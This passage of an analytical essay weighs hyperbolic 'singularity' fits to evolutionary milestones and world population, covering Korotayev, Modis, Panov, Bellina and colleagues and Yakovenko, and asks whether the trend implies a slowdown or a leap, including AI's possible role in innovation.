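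He replied in the 2025 paper that if one selects only a handful of the most important milestones, their importance is likely to last. His fit also depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. He thought people were unlikely to have overlooked a recent milestone, since they recognized the importance of the internet and AI at once.

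This is a reasonable defense of his own curve, which covers human history. It does little to support a law that is supposed to span four billion years, because he concedes that the older events hardly affect the result. It also doesn't address the opposite worry, that people rate recent events too highly. For example, the newest milestone on Modis's 2026 list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which is very close to listing Facebook.

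### A mechanism for the hyperbola

The case for a law would be stronger with an explanation of why milestones should follow a hyperbola. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, offer one based on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists.

In their model, new things arise as combinations of old ones. A combination of $i$ existing elements succeeds with a weight of $a^i$, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, so larger combinations succeed less often. Adding up all the possible combinations of $M$ elements gives a rate of innovation roughly proportional to $(1 + a)^M$. Each new element therefore multiplies the rate by $1 + a$. If $y$ is the rate, it follows that

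$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \ln(1 + a)\, y^2$$

and the solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1. The best fits give $a = 0.67$ for the Modis–Kurzweil series and $0.84$ for Panov's.

This is a gain because it derives the curve from a plausible process, but the support is limited. Bellina and colleagues say that they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assume that any combination of existing elements could matter. They also fit the model to the same two lists, so they can't use it to test whether the lists are biased. In official counts of US patents, which don't depend on historians' choices, they find roughly exponential growth since about 1860, with no singularity. Patents aren't milestones, but their growth shows that innovation by combination needn't be hyperbolic over time.

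The singularity in their model comes from treating time and the number of milestones as continuous, although real milestones occur one at a time. In the discrete version, the count is large but finite at every date, and the calculation can continue past $t^*$.

Bellina and colleagues also object that Korotayev and others mistakenly equate the milestone curve with the population curve. They model population as growing through pairs of people, and milestones as growing through combinations of every size. Fomin's argument counters this objection for human history, but not for the billions of years before it.

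### Dates that move

Bellina and colleagues estimated the singularity dates again, and most of them moved a long way:

| Series | Earlier date | Date from Bellina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 2029 | 2058 ± 17.8 years |
| Panov | 2027 | 2016 ± 2.9 years |
| World population | 2027 | 2084 ± 0.6 years |
| World economic output | 2005 | 2048 ± 0.4 years |

The date for the Modis–Kurzweil series seems to contain an error. Modis counted his years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet in 2015. Correcting this gives a date of about 2038, and the margin of error then includes Korotayev's 2029.

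The date for Panov's list depends heavily on a single interval. Bellina and colleagues fit a straight line to the lengths of the intervals but force it to pass through the last one, the 40 years after 1950. The slope is 0.608, so the singularity comes 40/0.608, or 66 years, after 1950. If the last interval had been 30 years, the same slope would have given 1999. The small margin of 2.9 years doesn't cover this uncertainty, and they call the choice of endpoint arbitrary. The population date moved by 57 years for a different reason. Growth stopped following the old curve, and the new fit includes data up to 2020.

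As another example of unstable dates, they write that Charlemagne would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. This misreads von Foerster and colleagues, who gave 300 and 30 years as the *errors* in predicting 2026. In the original, the population forecasts got closer to a fixed date as the data improved, so the example does not support Kelly's complaint.

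The milestone dates have no such record of converging. On Korotayev's curve for the Modis–Kurzweil series, the next milestone after the internet (1995) would come about 17 years later, in 2012. Modis now dates that next milestone, AI, to 2023. Adding it to the series would move the singularity date later than 2029.

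## Does the singularity mean a slowdown or a leap?

If Korotayev's hyperbolas describe a real pattern, that pattern has to break by 2027 or 2029. The equation doesn't determine how the pattern will break, and people who accept roughly the same curve disagree widely about what will follow.

### Rival readings

Kurzweil expects a leap, in which technology develops many orders of magnitude faster than before. Nazaretyan also took the curve almost literally, writing in a passage Korotayev quotes that around the middle of the century it "turns into a vertical" and the gaps between transitions vanish. He saw this as a fork for civilization. Korotayev objects that no calculation supports the mid-century date. Nazaretyan credited it to Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, but Snooks never tried to calculate a singularity, Kurzweil never fitted a hyperbola, and Panov calculated a date of 2004.

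Korotayev reads the date as an inflection point, after which global evolution will gradually slow. He thinks the slowing has already begun, as it did for world population and economic output, where he puts the turn in 1973.

Modis also expects a slowdown, but he bases this on a logistic curve. Plotted by milestone number, his measure of complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that is now near its peak. He supports this with an analogy to cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when it has mixed in completely, and complexity is greatest in between.

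The analogy gives a reason to expect complexity to fall eventually, but no reason to expect that now. It applies to closed systems, but Modis calls the world of his milestones an open one. His other example, the solar system, is roughly halfway through its life, but that estimate could be off by hundreds of millions of years in either direction. The timing of his peak therefore comes entirely from the fit.

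David LePoire, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, thinks of history as a learning curve. At its inflection point, only half of the discoveries have been made. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilization), so a symmetrical curve would have three more. He expects more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of looking after the environment to slow change. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, he argues that a slowdown would also have benefits, because fewer skills would become obsolete and there would be more time to test technologies before everyone depends on them.

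Panov sees the singularity as the end of one evolutionary regime and the start of another. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues divide the history of the universe into two "arms". In the first, matter formed atoms, galaxies and planets at a slowing pace after the Big Bang. In the second, life and civilization grew more complex at a quickening pace. They suggest that this second arm is now ending and ask whether a third will follow, perhaps with another slowdown. Panov has also studied slowing growth in science and technology, so his "post-singular" future differs from the leap Kurzweil predicts.

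### A book without a common answer

Korotayev and LePoire brought most of these positions together in *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, a 620-page collection published in 2020. They wanted to explain why today's rapid change might continue a very long trend, and to help people think about what could come next. The book moves from historical trends to models, future scenarios and philosophical questions. Korotayev's reanalysis of the two lists comes near the front, followed by a four-page update from Modis. Nazaretyan and Panov have chapters in the part on the future.

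Besides the outcome, the contributors disagree about whether a singularity can be forecast and when it would occur. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper 2020), a review of the book, reports that Modis calls forecasting a singularity "pure speculation". Snooks argues that the real long-term trend is exponential, which would mean there is no singularity date to interpret. Sergey Malkov accepts that biological and social evolution both grow hyperbolically but denies that they share a singularity. Sergey Dobrolyubov's model puts the singularity in the year 3930. Marc Widdowson tries to reconcile Panov's and Modis's data by treating history as a chain of logistic curves inside one larger logistic curve.

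Harper admires this variety and cites the social scientist Scott Page's advice to build as many models of a process as possible. That advice works when models simplify the same process in different ways, but these models differ on whether the process exists, so it makes no sense to average 2027 with 3930. The editors, Korotayev and LePoire, say in their summary in *The Singularity in Big History* that debate continues over whether change will speed up, slow down, level off or collapse.

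### The population analogy

Korotayev's main argument for a slowdown is based on world population. Population followed the same kind of hyperbola as the milestones, with nearly the same singularity date, until its growth slowed and it left the curve. He expects the pace of the milestones to slow in the same way.

The first half of the argument is right. The table compares his population formula, $215{,}000/(2027 - t)$ in millions, with United Nations figures from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

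| Year | Korotayev's formula | UN figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.69 billion |
| 1980 | 4.6 billion | 4.45 billion |
| 1990 | 5.8 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.17 billion |
| 2010 | 12.6 billion | 7.02 billion |
| 2020 | 30.7 billion | 7.89 billion |
| 2026 | 215 billion | 8.30 billion |

Growth fell behind the hyperbolic curve within a year or two of the date that Korotayev gives. On a hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so it should have been 1.85 percent in 1973 and 1.92 percent in 1975. The actual rates were 1.94 and 1.80 percent.

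Von Foerster's doomsday, Friday, November 13, 2026, has passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The choice of day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Other singularity dates had already passed, including Grinchenko's and the one Korotayev got from world output. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated two dates for human history, 1921 and 2025. Nothing went to infinity on any of these dates, which rules out only the most literal reading of them.

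After world population stopped following the hyperbola, the number of people added each year still rose until 1990, when it reached 93.7 million. It is expected to be about 69 million in 2026. The UN (2024) expects the total population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. If milestones behave like population, a "slowdown" could mean that their pace keeps rising for decades, but less steeply.

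### How old is the hyperbola?

Korotayev treats the population hyperbola as a pattern that lasted for millennia, but Yakovenko (2025) finds in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it lasted only about three centuries. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted one divided by the population against time. On such a graph, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date, so any departure is easy to see.

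From 10,000 to 3000 BC, Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth, so slow that the population took about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then sped up, following a curve that pointed to a singularity in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper curve that pointed to a singularity in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the data depart from this curve.

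If he is right, we can learn little from the populations of the last three centuries about a law that is supposed to cover four billion years. Only the last three events in Panov's Russian list fall within those centuries. The earlier break matters even more for the slowdown reading, because it shows that a trend can also break toward faster growth. Someone who had fitted the older curve in 1700 would have expected a singularity in 3130, and would have been wrong because growth accelerated.

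Yakovenko's population forecast looks much too low. His fitted curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, when the UN projects about 10 billion. The UN figure for mid-2026 is already above his peak, although he used World Bank data, which run slightly lower. He says a delay of a decade or two wouldn't change his main findings, but the UN projects a peak more than 50 years after his. His account of the past doesn't depend on this forecast.

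### What would population imply for milestones?

The link between population and milestones also becomes ambiguous once population growth is no longer hyperbolic. During hyperbolic growth, population size and the percentage growth rate rise together, so the data would look the same whichever one milestones depended on. In Fomin's argument they depend on growth, with one milestone each time the population multiplies by about 2.8, while in Kremer's the pace of invention depends on population size.

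Since the 1970s, these two versions have had very different implications for the same slowdown in population growth. On Fomin's version, the next milestone after 1991 would not come until the population reached about 15 billion, far more than the UN ever expects, so there may be no more milestones. On Kremer's version, milestones would come gradually faster for another 60 years, until the population peaks. If the rate is based on the 41 years between Panov's last two events, today's population would produce a milestone about every 19 years.

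The milestone lists don't settle this, because they contain no clear slowdown. The last interval in Panov's list is a little shorter than Korotayev's curve implies, so in 1991 the series was slightly ahead of the hyperbola, 18 years after population had begun to fall behind. In the Modis–Kurzweil series, the last interval is a little longer than the curve implies, but within the usual scatter. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown comes from population, economic output and other research on slowing innovation. It is legitimate to use this evidence, but the argument then depends on it, and the date of 2027 adds little.

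Bellina and colleagues make a more general objection. They agree that limited resources often slow growth, but their equations, like Korotayev's, contain no such limits. Nobody can tell from a fit to past acceleration when a limit will start to matter, so they call the singularity date "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". LePoire's work suggests the same conclusion. He asks how close a society would get to the singularity if its planet had no fossil fuels, or if nuclear power replaced them early. If the answer depends on energy, the turning point does too, and it can't be predicted from the hyperbola.

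### The milestones that were due

Both readings can be compared with events since the lists ended. Continuing the Panov series from 1991, with a singularity date of 2027 and intervals that shrink by a factor of 2.67, gives one set of dates for the comparison, and Modis published others.

| Forecast | Next milestones |
|---|---|
| Panov series, continued to 2027 | 2013, 2022, 2025 |
| Modis's exponential curve | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
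| Modis's logistic curve, before he counted AI | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Modis's logistic curve, with AI in 2023 | 2050–2052, 2085–2092, 2142–2163 |

The dates in the first row are not firm, because Korotayev's own fitted equation implies intervals that shrink more slowly and gives about 2011, 2020 and 2024 instead. A sympathetic reader could find events to match either set, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But each event in the series must be as important as the origin of farming, and by 2025 the series requires two such events within three years. It is far too early to judge whether recent events meet that standard, particularly since people tend to overrate them.

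Modis took the absence of new milestones as evidence against the singularity. By his count, the exponential trend predicted five more after the internet, and none had come. This is a fair test of that curve, in which the intervals between milestones shrink so fast that the milestones converge by about 2022, but a weaker test of Korotayev's hyperbola for the same list, which predicted only one new milestone by 2012 and doesn't converge until 2029.

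The case for the logistic curve was also weak. Modis found that it and the exponential fit his data about equally well, except at the most recent point, where the exponential was too high. His evidence for a slowdown rather than a leap therefore rested largely on the 45-year gap between the arrival of the internet and the earlier cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy.

In his 2025 paper, Modis revises the list to include AI as a milestone, dates it to 2023 and says it came ten years early. He had already named AI as a candidate for the 2033 milestone, so he did not simply invent it afterwards. The 2023 date is also closer to his logistic forecast of 2033 than to the exponential forecast of 2009.

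But an early milestone is evidence of faster change than his curve predicted. The 28 years from the internet to AI are the shortest interval on his list, and the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve. He still concludes that AI seems to reinforce his view that complexity has peaked. After refitting the curve, he moved the next milestone to around 2050.

This makes the forecast hard to test. Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects, which is a matter of judgment. Dating AI to the first successes of deep learning, around 2012, would match Korotayev's date for the Modis–Kurzweil series almost exactly, but waiting until AI has transformed most workplaces might give 2033 and confirm Modis's original forecast. The same technology can confirm a leap or a slowdown depending on how the compiler dates it, so the forecast needs a dating rule set in advance.

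### AI and the economy

If fewer births mean fewer inventors, slower population growth should eventually slow innovation. AI matters to the slowdown reading because innovation may not slow if AI systems do much of the inventing.

Even then, faster progress in AI may not speed up social change right away. LePoire notes that personal computers took about ten years to raise workers' productivity. With a similar delay, AI could improve quickly for years before economic growth picked up.

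World output gives Korotayev better support. He fits it with a squared hyperbola that has a singularity in 2005, which implies yearly growth of about 6 percent in 1973 and 20 percent in 1995. Actual growth never came near 20 percent, and in recent decades it has been around 3 percent. The economy left its accelerating path long before modern AI, though this doesn't rule out a new acceleration.

In 2025 Korotayev republished his argument that there is no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration of technology, but the same year Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev described human-level AI by 2027–2029 as almost certain and predicted a radical change in how humans evolve. Both positions can hold if AI changes how evolution works without speeding it up. Panov and colleagues had allowed for something like this in their third arm, where AI might develop separately from humanity or form a single system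 with it. They thought the second was already beginning.
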